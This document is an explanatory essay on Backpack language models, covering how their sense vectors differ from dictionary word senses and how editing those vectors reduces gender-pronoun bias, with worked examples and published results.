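# Limits on removing harmful associations by editing the sense components of words

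## Language models that build predictions from parts of words

A Backpack language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text by adding up fixed vectors, several for each word already in the text. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues introduced the design in *Backpack Language Models* (2023) as an alternative to the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They called the fixed vectors sense vectors, and hoped that people could correct a model's behaviour by changing one of them. For example, a model may tend to continue "the nurse said that" with "she", mainly because of one sense vector of "nurse". Shrinking that vector should then weaken the stereotype wherever "nurse" occurs.

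A harmful association is a link between a word and an attribute that the model should not express, such as the link between "nurse" and "she". The number of such links that editing a single vector can remove depends partly on engineering and may also depend on how word meanings work. Linguists have not settled where one meaning of a word ends and the next begins, how to treat meanings that vary by a regular pattern across many words, or how much of a meaning arises only when words combine.

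### Predicting the next word

A language model takes the text so far and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a model that assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the text "so long and thanks for". To write, the model picks a word according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and predicts again. The model's vocabulary actually consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but most common English words are single tokens, so the difference matters only occasionally.

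Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it assigns high probabilities to the words that come next in a huge body of text. The model learns whatever helps it predict those words. Jurafsky and Martin's examples of what a model could learn from prediction alone include the square root of 4, who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, and the habit of continuing "The professor said that" with "he".

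Inside the network each word is a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019). Words with similar uses end up with similar lists. To make a prediction, the network condenses the text so far into one more vector of the same length and compares it with the vector of every word in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The outcome for a word $w$ is its logit $z_w$, a raw score that can be any number, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

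$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The denominator is the same for every word. It therefore cancels when one probability is divided by another, and the ratio of "she" to "he" depends only on the difference between their logits:

$$\frac{p(\text{she})}{p(\text{he})} = e^{z_{\text{she}} - z_{\text{he}}}$$

A difference of 0 makes the two pronouns equally likely, and a difference of 2 makes "she" about 7.4 times as likely as "he".

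Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. A model with a perplexity of 20 is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. Perplexities are comparable only between models that are tested on the same text and split it into tokens in the same way.

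### The Backpack, step by step

A Transformer produces the vector that summarises the text through a stack of layers, each of which mixes information from all the preceding words in a non-linear way. The effect of changing the input vector for "nurse" therefore depends on everything else in the text, which is why Hewitt and colleagues regarded precise, predictable edits to Transformers as difficult. A Backpack still contains a Transformer, but uses it for a narrower task.

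The first ingredient is a set of $k$ sense vectors for each vocabulary item $x$, written $C(x)_1, \dots, C(x)_k$, which a small network produces from the ordinary word vector of $x$. These depend only on $x$, so "nurse" has the same sense vectors in a hospital novel as in a job advertisement. In most experiments $k$ is 16. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that makes 804,112 vectors, which after training amount to a large lookup table.

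A Transformer takes the text so far, $x_1, \dots, x_i$, and computes a contextualization weight $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ for every sense index $\ell$ and every position $j$. This is the weight that sense $\ell$ of the word at position $j$ receives in the prediction made at position $i$. The weights are never negative, and for each sense index they add up to one across the positions. So sense 10 of "nurse" shares a total weight of one with sense 10 of every other word in the text, not with the other fifteen senses of "nurse".

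The model then multiplies each sense vector by its weight and adds everything up:

$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

For a text of four tokens and $k = 16$, this is a sum of 64 vectors. The model then computes the logits by taking the dot product of $o_i$ with each candidate word's vector. If the columns of the matrix $E$ are these word vectors, the logits are $E^\top o_i$. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next word.

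No non-linear processing happens between the sum and the logits, and the whole appeal of the architecture rests on this. The logit of a word $w$ breaks up into separate terms,

$$z_w = \sum_{j}\sum_{\ell} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, \big(E_w \cdot C(x_j)_\ell\big),$$

where $E_w$ is the vector of $w$, and each term is the exact contribution of one sense of one word in the text. The idea has an older relative. Word2vec, a method from 2013 for learning word vectors, has a variant that predicts a missing word from the plain average of the vectors around it. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this is a Backpack with one sense vector per word and equal weights. What they added was several vectors per word, and a powerful network to decide how much each of them should count.

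### Why an edit carries over from text to text

Suppose someone adds a vector $\Delta$ to one sense vector of "nurse". In any text where "nurse" stands at position $j$, the logits change by $\alpha_{\ell ij}\, E^\top \Delta$. If "nurse" occurs twice, the two weights add. $E^\top \Delta$ is the same in every text, and only the weight varies. Since the weight cannot be negative, an edit that lowers "she" relative to "he" in one text can never raise it in another. Hewitt and colleagues describe such an edit as applying identically in all contexts up to a non-negative weight.

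The argument requires the weights to stay the same after the edit. For a given text they do, because the Transformer that computes them takes the ordinary word vectors as input, not the sense vectors. However, all sense vectors come from one shared network, and changing that network, or the ordinary vector of "nurse", would affect other things as well. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each edited sense vector its own parameters. The weights are guaranteed to stay the same for only one prediction at a time. Once an edited model writes "he" where it would have written "she", the text is different, and so are the weights for everything that follows.

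Editing a word's sense vectors also leaves the Transformer's weights unchanged, which limits what the edit can remove. After reading "nurse", the Transformer may put more weight on a sense of a neighbouring word that leans toward "she", and changing the sense vectors of "nurse" will not undo that. The vocabulary limits edits too, because "Nurse" with a capital letter can be a separate token with its own sense vectors, which an edit to "nurse" does not change.

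The algebra shows that the contributions are exact, and Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) also checked this directly in *Differential Backpack Language Models*. They took 300 positions in a test text and removed the ten largest contributions at each, one at a time. The change in the logit matched the calculated contribution to about one part in a million. When they put a non-linear layer between the sum and the logits, the typical contribution was off by more than 40%.

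The same paper drops the rule that weights cannot be negative. Under that rule, a sense can be added to a prediction or ignored, but not subtracted. In the differential Backpack, each sense's weights are the difference of two softmax outputs, $\text{softmax}_1 - \lambda_\ell\, \text{softmax}_2$, where $\lambda_\ell$ is a strength that the model learns for each sense index, so a weight can fall below zero. For example, when "bank" moved from a river context to a financial one, the weight of a finance-related sense vector rose from 0.33 to 0.46, and that of a river-related one fell from −0.10 to −0.50. In an ordinary Backpack, the river-related weight barely changed, from 0.07 to 0.06. The general pattern is less clear, since Skianis and colleagues found that negative weights matter about as much after words with a single meaning as after words with many. Predictions are still a linear sum,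 so each sense's contribution can still be calculated exactly. Negative weights complicate editing, though, because removing a "she"-leaning sense makes "she" more likely wherever that sense has a negative weight.

### What the design costs

Hewitt and colleagues trained a Backpack with 170 million parameters, of which 124 million belonged to the Transformer that computes the weights and nearly all the rest to the sense vectors. On held-out web text it reached a perplexity of 20.1, against 20.2 for an ordinary Transformer with 124 million parameters. The Backpack did better on a test of predicting words from distant context (37.5% correct against 34.9%) and worse on a test of English grammar (76.3% against 81.9%). It also took about 1.4 times as long to run. Adding sense vectors to a full-sized Transformer therefore barely improved its predictions, as measured by perplexity.

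Backpacks compare less favorably with Transformers of equal size. At about 70 million parameters, Skianis and colleagues measured perplexities of 24.60 for an ordinary Backpack and 21.09 for a Transformer on Wikipedia text. At 350 million parameters, on web text, the figures were 20.48 and 18.02. Signed weights narrowed the gap, lowering the Backpack figures to 23.52 and 19.96. Sense vectors use parameters that could otherwise go to layers, and this explains more of the gap than the linear sum does. A Transformer cut down to the Backpack's eight layers scored 23.38, while adding a non-linear layer after the sum improved the ordinary Backpack by only about 0.6 points. However, perplexity is an average over all words, so a small average increase does not rule out that a weighted sum handles particular combinations of words badly.

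The number of sense vectors matters a good deal. Hewitt and colleagues trained smaller Backpacks on a shortened schedule and varied only $k$:

| Sense vectors per word ($k$) | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.6 |
| 4 | 29.3 |
| 16 | 26.0 |
| 64 | 24.1 |

Going from one vector to four brings most of the gain, while going from 16 to 64 adds less than two points. The number of vectors per word, $k$, also matters for editing. With only one, shrinking the vector for "nurse" would weaken the word's association with hospitals and patients as well as with the pronoun. With several, the pronoun association can be in a separate vector, though the architecture doesn't force this.

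All of this work is on small models. Researchers have tested the edits described below only in Backpacks with up to about 350 million parameters. Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026), in *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, trained a Backpack around a Transformer of 762 million parameters, but they used it to adapt an English model to other languages and did not try to remove biases. The openly available Llama 3.1 has a version with 405 billion parameters, more than a thousand times the size of the largest edited Backpack, and Jurafsky and Martin put the upper end of current models at many trillions. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, found that converting an ordinary trained model into a Backpack badly damaged its predictions, so there is no easy way to use an existing large model instead.

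### Three ways to edit a sense, and two ways to judge the result

A sense edit is any change to a sense vector or its weight intended to alter the model's behaviour. Researchers have used three kinds.

Scaling multiplies the vector by a number, usually between zero and one. Multiplying by zero removes the sense. Because the model multiplies the vector by its weight, halving the vector has the same effect as halving the weight.

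Projection is more selective because it removes only the part of the vector that points in a chosen direction. If $u$ is a unit vector in that direction, the sense vector $v$ becomes $v - (v \cdot u)\,u$, and the editor may add a new part in place of the old one. Hewitt and colleagues used this method in 2023 to replace "Apple" with "HP" in the sense vectors of "MacBook".

In fine-tuning, the editor supplies an example of the behaviour to encourage or discourage, and further training determines the change. Hewitt and colleagues' 2024 method picks about ten sense vectors per example, choosing those that receive more weight in the example than in ordinary text. It adjusts these vectors and freezes nearly everything else, including the network that computes the weights.

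Whether any edit has worked depends on its reach and its specificity. Reach is how many of the contexts containing the harmful association the edit changes, and specificity is how well it leaves everything else alone. Hewitt and colleagues tested both in 2024. To test reach, they trained on bare sentences such as "The nurse said" and tested on less formulaic ones, such as "I went over to talk to the nurse". They counted a test sentence as a success if the probabilities of "he" and "she" ended up within a factor of 1.5 of each other.

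To keep the edits specific, they limited how much worse the edited model could become at predicting general text. Its average $-\log p$ could rise by at most 0.1% in the loosest setting and 0.001% in the strictest. This limit is necessary but not very sensitive, because "nurse" is rare in general text and an edit could ruin predictions involving the word without changing the average much. So they also used hard negatives, which are test cases close to the edited behaviour where the edit should have no effect. For pronouns, these were texts that had already referred to a person as "he" or "she", where the model should keep using the same pronoun.

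### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose one sense vector of "nurse", at full weight, would add 6 to the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". In a text where this sense has a weight of 0.3, it contributes 1.8. If all the other senses of the words in the text add a total of 0.2, the difference is 2.0, and "she" is $e^{2.0} \approx 7.4$ times as likely as "he". Removing the sense leaves a difference of 0.2, and the ratio drops to $e^{0.2} \approx 1.2$.

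In text B the same sense has a weight of only 0.1, while the rest of the text adds 0.6.

| | Weight of the sense | Its contribution | Everything else | she/he before | she/he after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Text B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

The architecture guarantees that the edit is identical in both texts and pushes in the same direction. But the edit has a much smaller effect in text B, where other parts of the sum carry half of the association. By the factor-of-1.5 standard, it fixes text A but not text B, even though text B was less biased to begin with.

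A stronger edit does not solve this, because no single value balances both texts. To bring text B to an even ratio through this sense alone, an editor would have to change the sense's value from 6 to −6, so that it contributes −0.6 and cancels the rest. In text A the same vector would then contribute −1.8, and "he" would become about five times as likely as "she". Finding out how much of a real association comes from one sense vector, and how much from everything else, requires measurement. In the 2023 experiments on profession nouns, removing one sense reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

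### Senses in the linguist's sense

The word "sense" had a settled use long before Backpacks. A word sense is one of a word's meanings, as a dictionary or a linguist would list it. For example, "nurse" has one sense for a person who looks after patients and another for drinking something slowly, as in nursing a beer. Linguists call it homonymy when unrelated meanings share a form, as with the bank of a river and the bank that holds savings. If the meanings are related, they call it polysemy. "Newspaper," for instance, can mean the
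 printed paper or the company that publishes it.

Hewitt and colleagues warn against equating sense vectors with the meanings listed in a dictionary. Training doesn't use a dictionary, and every token gets the same number of sense vectors, however many meanings it has. When $k = 16$, a comma has 16 sense vectors, as does a word with thirty listed meanings.

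## How sense vectors differ from dictionary senses

The comma has little dictionary meaning but still has sixteen sense vectors, so they must encode something else. Hewitt and colleagues call it "predictive utility", which is whatever about a word helps the model guess the text around it. They still use the name "sense vector" because the vectors divide up a word's possible uses, though along different lines from a dictionary. This is a problem for editing because the model may not have a vector for the meaning someone wants to change, such as "rock" when the topic is music.

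### Two definitions

In computational linguistics a word sense is usually an entry in an inventory such as WordNet, a database that lists the meanings of English words. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, give the standard formulation. The inventory supplies a finite set of senses $S(w) = \{s_1, \dots, s_n\}$ for a word $w$, and to disambiguate the word in a context $c$ is to pick the likeliest one:

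$$s^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{s_i \in S(w)} P(s_i \mid w, c)$$

Lexicographers decide how many senses there are, and each occurrence of the word gets exactly one.

A sense vector $C(x)_\ell$ has no definition and affects predictions only through the scores $E^\top C(x)_\ell$, one for each token in the vocabulary. Sun and Hewitt (2023), in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, call these scores the "meaning or use" of the vector.

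The model uses all sixteen sense vectors of "nurse" in every prediction that follows the word, rather than picking one. Each vector represents which other words become more or less likely once "nurse" has appeared, whereas a dictionary entry describes what a nurse is.

Sense vectors can still match dictionary senses. "Bank" appears near different words when it means a riverbank and when it means a savings bank, so separating the two meanings helps a model predict words. But it is equally useful to separate "science" in "science fiction" from "science" as something people contrast with religion, a distinction that dictionaries don't make.

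### The vectors of "science" and "the"

To interpret a vector, researchers list the words to which it gives the highest scores. Hewitt and colleagues did this for five of the sixteen vectors of "science". Some of their top words were:

| Index of the vector | Words with high scores |
|---|---|
| 3 | fiction, literacy, denial |
| 7 | replication, citation, Hubble |
| 8 | clones, experiments, rats |
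| 9 | religion, religions, hydra |
| 10 | settled, settle, unsett |

These are hardly five meanings of "science", since the word refers to much the same thing in "science literacy", "science and religion" and "the science is settled". The vector at index 3 holds words that come directly after "science", the one at index 9 holds mostly words about a subject that people discuss alongside it, and the one at index 10 holds a stock phrase. "Unsett" is a piece of "unsettled", but it is unclear why "hydra" appears. The lists show only a small part of each vector, which also gives a score to every other token in the vocabulary.

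The sense vectors of grammatical words resemble dictionary senses even less. *Interpretability and Controllability of Backpack LMs*, a Stanford student project by Chen and Kim that Hewitt mentored, examines "the", which has the same form before singular and plural nouns. The word's vector at index 5 gives very low scores to plural verbs such as "were", "have" and "remain". The model chose singular verbs more often when Chen and Kim scaled this vector up, and plural verbs more often when they scaled it down.

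The model seems to store much of a noun's grammatical number in the contextualization weights rather than in the noun's sense vectors. Chen and Kim took pairs of sentences such as "the author laughs and smiles" and "the authors laugh and smile", and copied the weights from the plural sentence into the singular one without changing the words. The model then rated a plural verb as more likely in all 20 cases, despite the singular subject. In simpler sentences this happened in only 7 out of 20 cases, so the noun's own vectors also matter. An editor who looked for "plural" only among the vectors of "authors" would miss much of what encodes grammatical number.

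### Why one index has a similar role in many words

The third dictionary entries for "pizza" and "interest" are unrelated, but in a Backpack the two words' vectors at index 3 play similar roles. The vector for "pizza" favours "cutter" and "maker", and the one for "interest" favours "rate" and "groups". Hewitt and colleagues labelled four such roles by reading the words the vectors favoured most.

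| Index | Role | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The next word or word piece | pizza: cutter; interest: rate |
| 7 | Associations of proper names | Apple: iCloud; Messi: Argentina |
| 12 | General relatedness | tasty: delicious; quickly: fast |
| 14 | Objects of verbs, and nouns that go with a noun | build: bridges; appreciate: nuance |

There are two suggested explanations. The first is that a shared network produces all the sense vectors. It has a separate block of outputs for each index, so it computes the vector at index 12, for example, by applying the same function to every word's ordinary vector. Words with similar ordinary vectors therefore tend to get similar vectors at each index. The network was designed this way to reduce the number of parameters. A separate table of all the sense vectors would need about 618 million, whereas the shared network needs about 46 million.

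The second explanation is that each index has its own pair of matrices for computing the weights, and these apply to all words alike. Chen and Kim noticed that the model often gives a high weight to index 3 of the word just before the one being predicted. If index 3 usually matters in that position, the most useful thing to store there is which words tend to come next. Hewitt and colleagues did not run an experiment to separate the two explanations, but training a Backpack with a free-standing table could do so.

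The sense indices fit their labels only loosely. Index 10 carries gendered pronouns for "nurse" and other profession nouns, but "settled" for "science". The numbering is also arbitrary. In Sun and Hewitt's Chinese model, index 10 completes words, so for the character for "sky" it favours the character that turns it into "Tianjin". Index 12 holds related characters, such as those for "early" and "night", and its match with index 12 in the English model is presumably chance.

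### What the vectors record about word similarity

Sense vectors do contain a lot of information about words, as tests of lexical similarity show. In these tests people rate how similar or related two words are, and researchers check whether the vectors rank the pairs in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500 test similarity (the latter only of verbs), and RG-65 and WordSim-353 test relatedness, so that "coffee" and "cup" can score well on the second kind but not on the first. Hewitt and colleagues compared their Backpack with older word vectors and with GPT-J, a Transformer with 6 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as the Backpack:

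| | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | RG-65 | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.442 | 0.367 | 0.679 | 0.684 |
| GPT-J word vectors | 0.492 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.673 |
| Backpack, index 12 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Backpack, index 14 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.655 |
| Backpack, least similar index | 0.540 | 0.471 | 0.653 | 0.607 |

Index 14, the one for objects of verbs, does best on verbs, which makes sense if similar verbs take similar objects. The measure in the last row, which treats two words as similar only if their vectors are similar at every index, does best on SimLex-999.

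However, these tests present words without any context, so they can't establish whether a vector corresponds to one meaning of a word. If anything, the results suggest that it doesn't. Skianis and colleagues trained a differential Backpack, the kind with negative weights, with 64 vectors per word. The vectors at 37 of the 64 indices each had a correlation above 0.6 with human ratings on WordSim-353, compared with 8 of 64 in an ordinary Backpack. The vectors are not copies of one another, since two vectors of the same word have an average cosine similarity of only 0.14. But 37 of them are each a decent guide to what a word is generally related to, which we wouldn't expect if each vector represented a separate dictionary sense.

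The training task also affects what the vectors encode. Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2025), in *iBERT*, adapted the Backpack into an encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector for other programs to use. They gave each token eight sense vectors and trained the model first to fill in missing words, then to place sentences of similar style close together. The vectors at index 2 came to correspond to humour, sarcasm, metaphor and offensiveness, and those at index 1 to capital letters and text emojis. Removing the vectors at an index brought the styles matched to it closer to their opposites, by 66% for index 3 (lower-case text and misspellings) but only 7% for index 7 (determiners and certainty). Other styles mostly moved much less.

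The vectors are again less specialized than their labels imply. When Anand and colleagues tested how well each index alone could distinguish sentences with emojis from sentences without them, six of the eight got the same score, 0.94. They matched lower-case text to index 3 even though six other indices detected it better. They also found that specialization weakened when the training examples identified only authors and not styles, and they suspect that indices 6 and 7 encode some meaning as well as style. So a model with this architecture can learn vectors for sarcasm or capital letters, and whether it learns vectors for word senses depends on what helps in training.

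### Words whose vectors do match their meanings

For a few words, sense vectors match dictionary senses well. In their differential Backpack, Skianis and colleagues found one vector for "rock" that favoured "canyon" and another that favoured "garage", "punk", "gig" and "pop", the same distinction between stone and music that dictionaries make. In an ordinary Backpack, the two vectors most specific to "rock" each mixed these meanings. One favoured "punk", "metal" and "shale", and the other favoured "bedrock", "punk" and "Stones".

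The weights on a word's sense vectors change with context. For example, the weight of the river-related vector for "bank" fell to −0.50 in a financial context. Weights also changed in the ordinary Backpack, where the weight of a finance-related vector rose from 0.09 to 0.36 when the context became financial.

I would not read too much into "rock" or "bank", because they are easy cases. Each word's meanings are far apart and occur in very different texts. Skianis and colleagues also chose the vectors by reading their top words and compared only two contexts for "bank". They say the signal is cleanest for words whose meanings separate sharply.

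Chen and Kim found a subtler match for "black". They examined which contributions from the surrounding words make the model predict "black" over other words, and grouped the alternatives that similar contributions rule out. At index 0, "white" was grouped with "European", "British" and "German". At index 1, it was grouped with "red" and "short". The first group suggests race or nationality, and the second mostly visual appearance. The raw vectors of "white" had nearly the same neighbours at both indices, so the difference in meaning appeared only when Chen and Kim took the weights into account. This suggests looking for word senses in patterns of weights as well as in single vectors.

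### Two tests across many words

Word-in-Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two short texts. The uses of "stream" in "stream of consciousness" and "two streams of development", for example, count as different. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados created the test in *WiC* (2018) because a single fixed vector per word cannot represent such changes in meaning. According to *Word Usage Similarity Estimation with Sentence Representations and Automatic Substitutes* (2019), the pairs come from WordNet, Wiktionary and a dictionary of verbs, and people get about 80.5% of them right.

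Skianis and colleagues tried four ways of representing the shared word: the internal state of the Transformer that computes the weights, the weights that the word's vectors receive at its own position, the weights they receive later in the text, and the weighted sum. For each, they measured the similarity between the two occurrences and counted the meaning as the same if the similarity was above a threshold fitted on training pairs. On 638 test pairs, every method scored between 53% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%, and negative weights made no reliable difference.

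This is weak evidence against a match, because the models may be too small for the test. Even the Transformer's internal state, which can represent context in any way, reached only 56–58%. Much larger models also make many errors. On a similar set of new pairs, Zhou and colleagues measured 59.1% for a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, nearly fifty times the size of the larger Backpack in this test, and 75.1% for one with 70 billion. (They asked the models in words, so the scores are not strictly comparable.) The negative weights alone gave one faint positive sign, reaching 55.3% in the larger Backpack and 54.2% in the smaller one, both a little more than two standard errors above chance.

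The other test checks whether the negative weights mainly cancel wrong meanings, as with "bank". If they do, removing them should worsen predictions most after words with many meanings. Skianis and colleagues set all negative weights in a trained model to zero, rescaled the rest, and measured how much $-\log p$ rose for the next token. It rose by 2.45 after words with one sense in WordNet and by 2.24 after words with eight or more. The rise was largest, at 3.0 or above, after punctuation, word pieces and other tokens that WordNet doesn't list.

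That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the general purpose of negative weights is disambiguation. But the intervention raised perplexity from 23.5 to 350, and such a large degradation could easily hide a small effect of word meaning. The intervention also tests only what negative weights do, and a vector could match a word sense without ever receiving a negative weight.

### Whether linguistic puzzles still matter

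If sense vectors are not word senses, an editor can perhaps ignore linguists' disagreement over where one word sense ends and another begins. Pronoun bias supports this view. To find the vector to shrink, the editor subtracts each vector's score for "he" from its score for "she" and picks the vector with the largest difference. No dictionary lists "female" as a meaning of "nurse", and the subtraction gives the same result whether "nurse" has two meanings or five.

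Someone has to decide what to change before any arithmetic can start, and people describe harmful associations in terms of meaning. For example, they want the model to stop assuming that a nurse is a woman, but to keep using "she" for a nurse the text has already introduced as a woman. The model contains only lists of scores and the weights on them, so someone has to translate that goal into a change of scores. The resulting change can cover too much (poor specificity) or too little (poor reach).

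Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that this holds for AI in general. They say that humans and machines divide the world into different concepts, so controlling a machine is a problem of communication. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity tracks fairly well whether a text is positive or negative. They would give it its own name, because calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume, without checking, that it matches the human concept. Calling a sense vector "the music sense of rock" carries the same risk.

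They also answer two objections. The first is that larger models will converge on human concepts. They reply that models still respond in baffling ways to small changes in a prompt, and that superhuman systems will have concepts people lack. The second is that ordinary language can already describe any machine concept. They concede that it may, but only with long and clumsy descriptions. This is a significant concession for editing, because an editor needs a description only once and can supply examples of the desired behaviour instead.

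Specifying an edit with examples can still require distinguishing word senses. Someone has to choose the examples, as well as the hard negatives on which the edit should have no effect. This takes no theory of meaning if the edit should apply to every use of a word. But if it should apply only to some uses, the editor must sort them, and it matters whether people agree on how to do so.

### Trying both views on "rock" and "science"

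Suppose a model leans toward "he" in texts about rock music, and an editor wants to correct this without affecting texts about geology. In the differential Backpack, the editor could start by shrinking the music vector. In an ordinary Backpack, where both vectors mix the meanings, shrinking either would weaken "shale" along with "punk". Projection could remove the difference between "he" and "she" and leave most other scores nearly unchanged, but it would also alter the pronouns in geology texts.

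There is a further option, which is to change both mixed vectors at once. As an invented example, let their weights be 0.4 and 0.2 in a music text, and 0.2 and 0.4 in a geology text. Write $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the changes to each vector's score for "he" minus its score for "she". To lower the difference by 1.2 in the music text and leave the geology text alone, the editor needs

$$0.4\,d_1 + 0.2\,d_2 = -1.2, \qquad 0.2\,d_1 + 0.4\,d_2 = 0,$$

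which gives $d_1 = -4$ and $d_2 = 2$. The edit then follows a word sense for which the model has no separate vector. This works only if the weights differ reliably between the two meanings. In a geology text where both weights are 0.3, the same edit would lower the difference by 0.6, and if the weights always stood in the same proportion there would be no solution at all. So for "rock" the mixed vectors are less of an obstacle than they look, and more depends on how consistently the weights track meaning. The Word-in-Context result leaves that open.

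Someone editing the sense vectors of "rock" also has to know which texts are about music. This is easy here because hardly anyone would confuse the two meanings, but it still requires a judgement about word senses.

"Science" has no separate meanings to sort, but translating an editor's aim into a change to its vectors is still a problem. Shrinking the vector at index 3 might make the model suggest "denial" less often after "science", but it would also weaken "science fiction" and "science literacy". An editor might also want the model to describe science as settled less often. The vector at index 10 promotes both "settled" and the beginning of "unsettled", so shrinking it would make both less likely without necessarily changing which one ranks higher. A better edit would target the difference between the two words. To see that the vector promotes both, the editor has to inspect its scores,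 which doesn't require deciding how many meanings "science" has.

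## Reducing gender bias by turning down a sense vector

Researchers who scale or remove sense vectors to reduce bias have worked mostly on pronouns, because the link between an occupation and a pronoun is easy to express as a change in scores. "He" and "she" are single tokens that can fill the same place in a sentence, so researchers can compute how strongly each sense vector favours one over the other.

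### Which associations are harmful

A model's preference for one pronoun is harmful when neither the meaning of the word the pronoun refers to nor the rest of the text supports that preference. For example, a model that continues "the nurse said that" with "she" relies on a stereotype if the text hasn't given the nurse's gender. After "the grandmother said that", "she" follows from the meaning of "grandmother". If the text has already called the nurse "he", switching to "she" is a mistake.

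Edits that blur this distinction do damage. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, contrast "The salesperson laughed because", where a model should give "he" and "she" similar probabilities, with "The king laughed because", where it should prefer "he". They edited several Llama models, which are ordinary Transformers, and measured how much the pronouns still depended on each kind of gender. For each noun they took the probability of "he" minus that of "she", called it $y$, and fitted

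$$y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b_0,$$

where $x_s$ scores the word's stereotypical gender and $x_f$ its factual gender. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, an earlier editing method cut $a_s$ from 0.262 to 0.069, but it also cut $a_f$ from 0.333 to 0.090. The new method, which tries to protect factual gender, kept $a_f$ at 0.209 and left $a_s$ at 0.140. Protecting "king" cost more than a third of the improvement on "salesperson".

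A Backpack mostly avoids this problem when the edit is limited to one word. "Grandmother" has its own sense vectors, so editing those of "nurse" doesn't change them. The problem returns when someone scales the vectors at one index for the whole vocabulary, as in one of the studies discussed below.

Some differences between groups are also real and relevant. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the United States draft, which applies to men and not to women, so a model that treats the two alike gets the law wrong. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for treating all groups the same. They then wrote 16,000 questions, half of which require telling groups apart. Two models that scored 0.95 or more on popular fairness tests rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Instructing models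 to be unbiased usually made their answers worse. For example, after being told to be fair, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, think that models can recognize such differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier answer. They had ten models decide whether group membership should matter to a question before answering it. On the value-based half of the benchmark, this method recognized relevant differences best in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Whichever diagnosis is right, the correct treatment depends on the question. But a sense edit applies the same change to every text that contains the word, and only the contextualization weight still varies.

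The association between "nurse" and women is harmful in some uses, such as guessing the gender of an unknown nurse, but can be needed in others. Most nurses are women, and a model needs that fact to answer questions about the workforce. It must also encode a stereotype to recognize it, as Wang and colleagues note with the example of women and shopping. The bias experiments on Backpacks did not test whether an edited model still predicts "women" after "most nurses are".

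### Removing one vector from forty professions

Hewitt and colleagues tested how much of the bias comes from the vector at index 10, where they had found gendered pronouns. They took forty nouns, including "nurse", "CEO", "mechanic", "librarian" and "hairdresser", from WinoBias, a dataset of stereotypically male and female occupations. They put each noun into thirteen short openings, such as "My CEO said that" and "The CEO was with the car. Then". Each opening names one profession, gives no clue to gender, and can be continued with a pronoun.

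For each text they divided the probability of the likelier pronoun by that of the other, and averaged the results:

$$\text{bias} = \text{mean}\left[\max\left(\frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})},\ \frac{p(\text{she})}{p(\text{he})}\right)\right]$$

A model that always gave "he" and "she" equal probabilities would score 1. The larger ratio counts in each text, so turning a preference for "she" into an equally strong preference for "he" doesn't improve the score.

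They tried two edits. In the first, they completely removed the vector at index 10 from the profession noun. In the second, they fitted the amount to remove for each profession, using five separate openings such as "The nurse came into the room. When". For comparison, they took an ordinary Transformer, subtracted the word vector of "she" from that of "he", treated the result as a gender direction, and removed that direction from each profession's vector.

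| | Bias ratio | Share of the distance to 1 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unedited | 7.02 | |
| Gender direction removed | 6.72 | 5% |
| Amount fitted per profession | 7.02 | 0% |
| Backpack, unedited | 4.34 | |
| Index 10 removed | 2.88 | 44% |
| Amount fitted per profession | 2.16 | 65% |

The percentages measure progress toward a ratio of 1. The unedited Backpack's ratio of 4.34 is 3.34 above that target, and removing the vector lowers it by 1.46, which is 44% of the distance to 1 but 34% of the ratio itself. If we count only the two pronouns, a ratio of 4.34 means 81% for one and 19% for the other, and 2.16 means 68% and 32%. The drop to 2.16 is a large improvement, but the average is still above the factor of 1.5 that Hewitt and colleagues later adopted as their standard for a balanced text.

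Extreme cases also have a large effect on an average of ratios. Suppose one profession has a ratio of 2 and another a ratio of 12, for an average of 7. Reducing the second ratio to 4 lowers the average to 3, although the first is unchanged. The published averages do not show how evenly the improvement spread over the forty nouns.

The poor result for the Transformer applies to one kind of edit, removing a direction from a profession's word vector. This edit achieves little because the vector is the input to many non-linear layers, which can recover gender from whatever else it contains. Limisiewicz and colleagues did reduce bias in Transformers by changing layers further up, cutting the influence of stereotypes by about half or more in most of their tests. Hewitt and colleagues could not explain why the Backpack was less biased than the Transformer before any editing.

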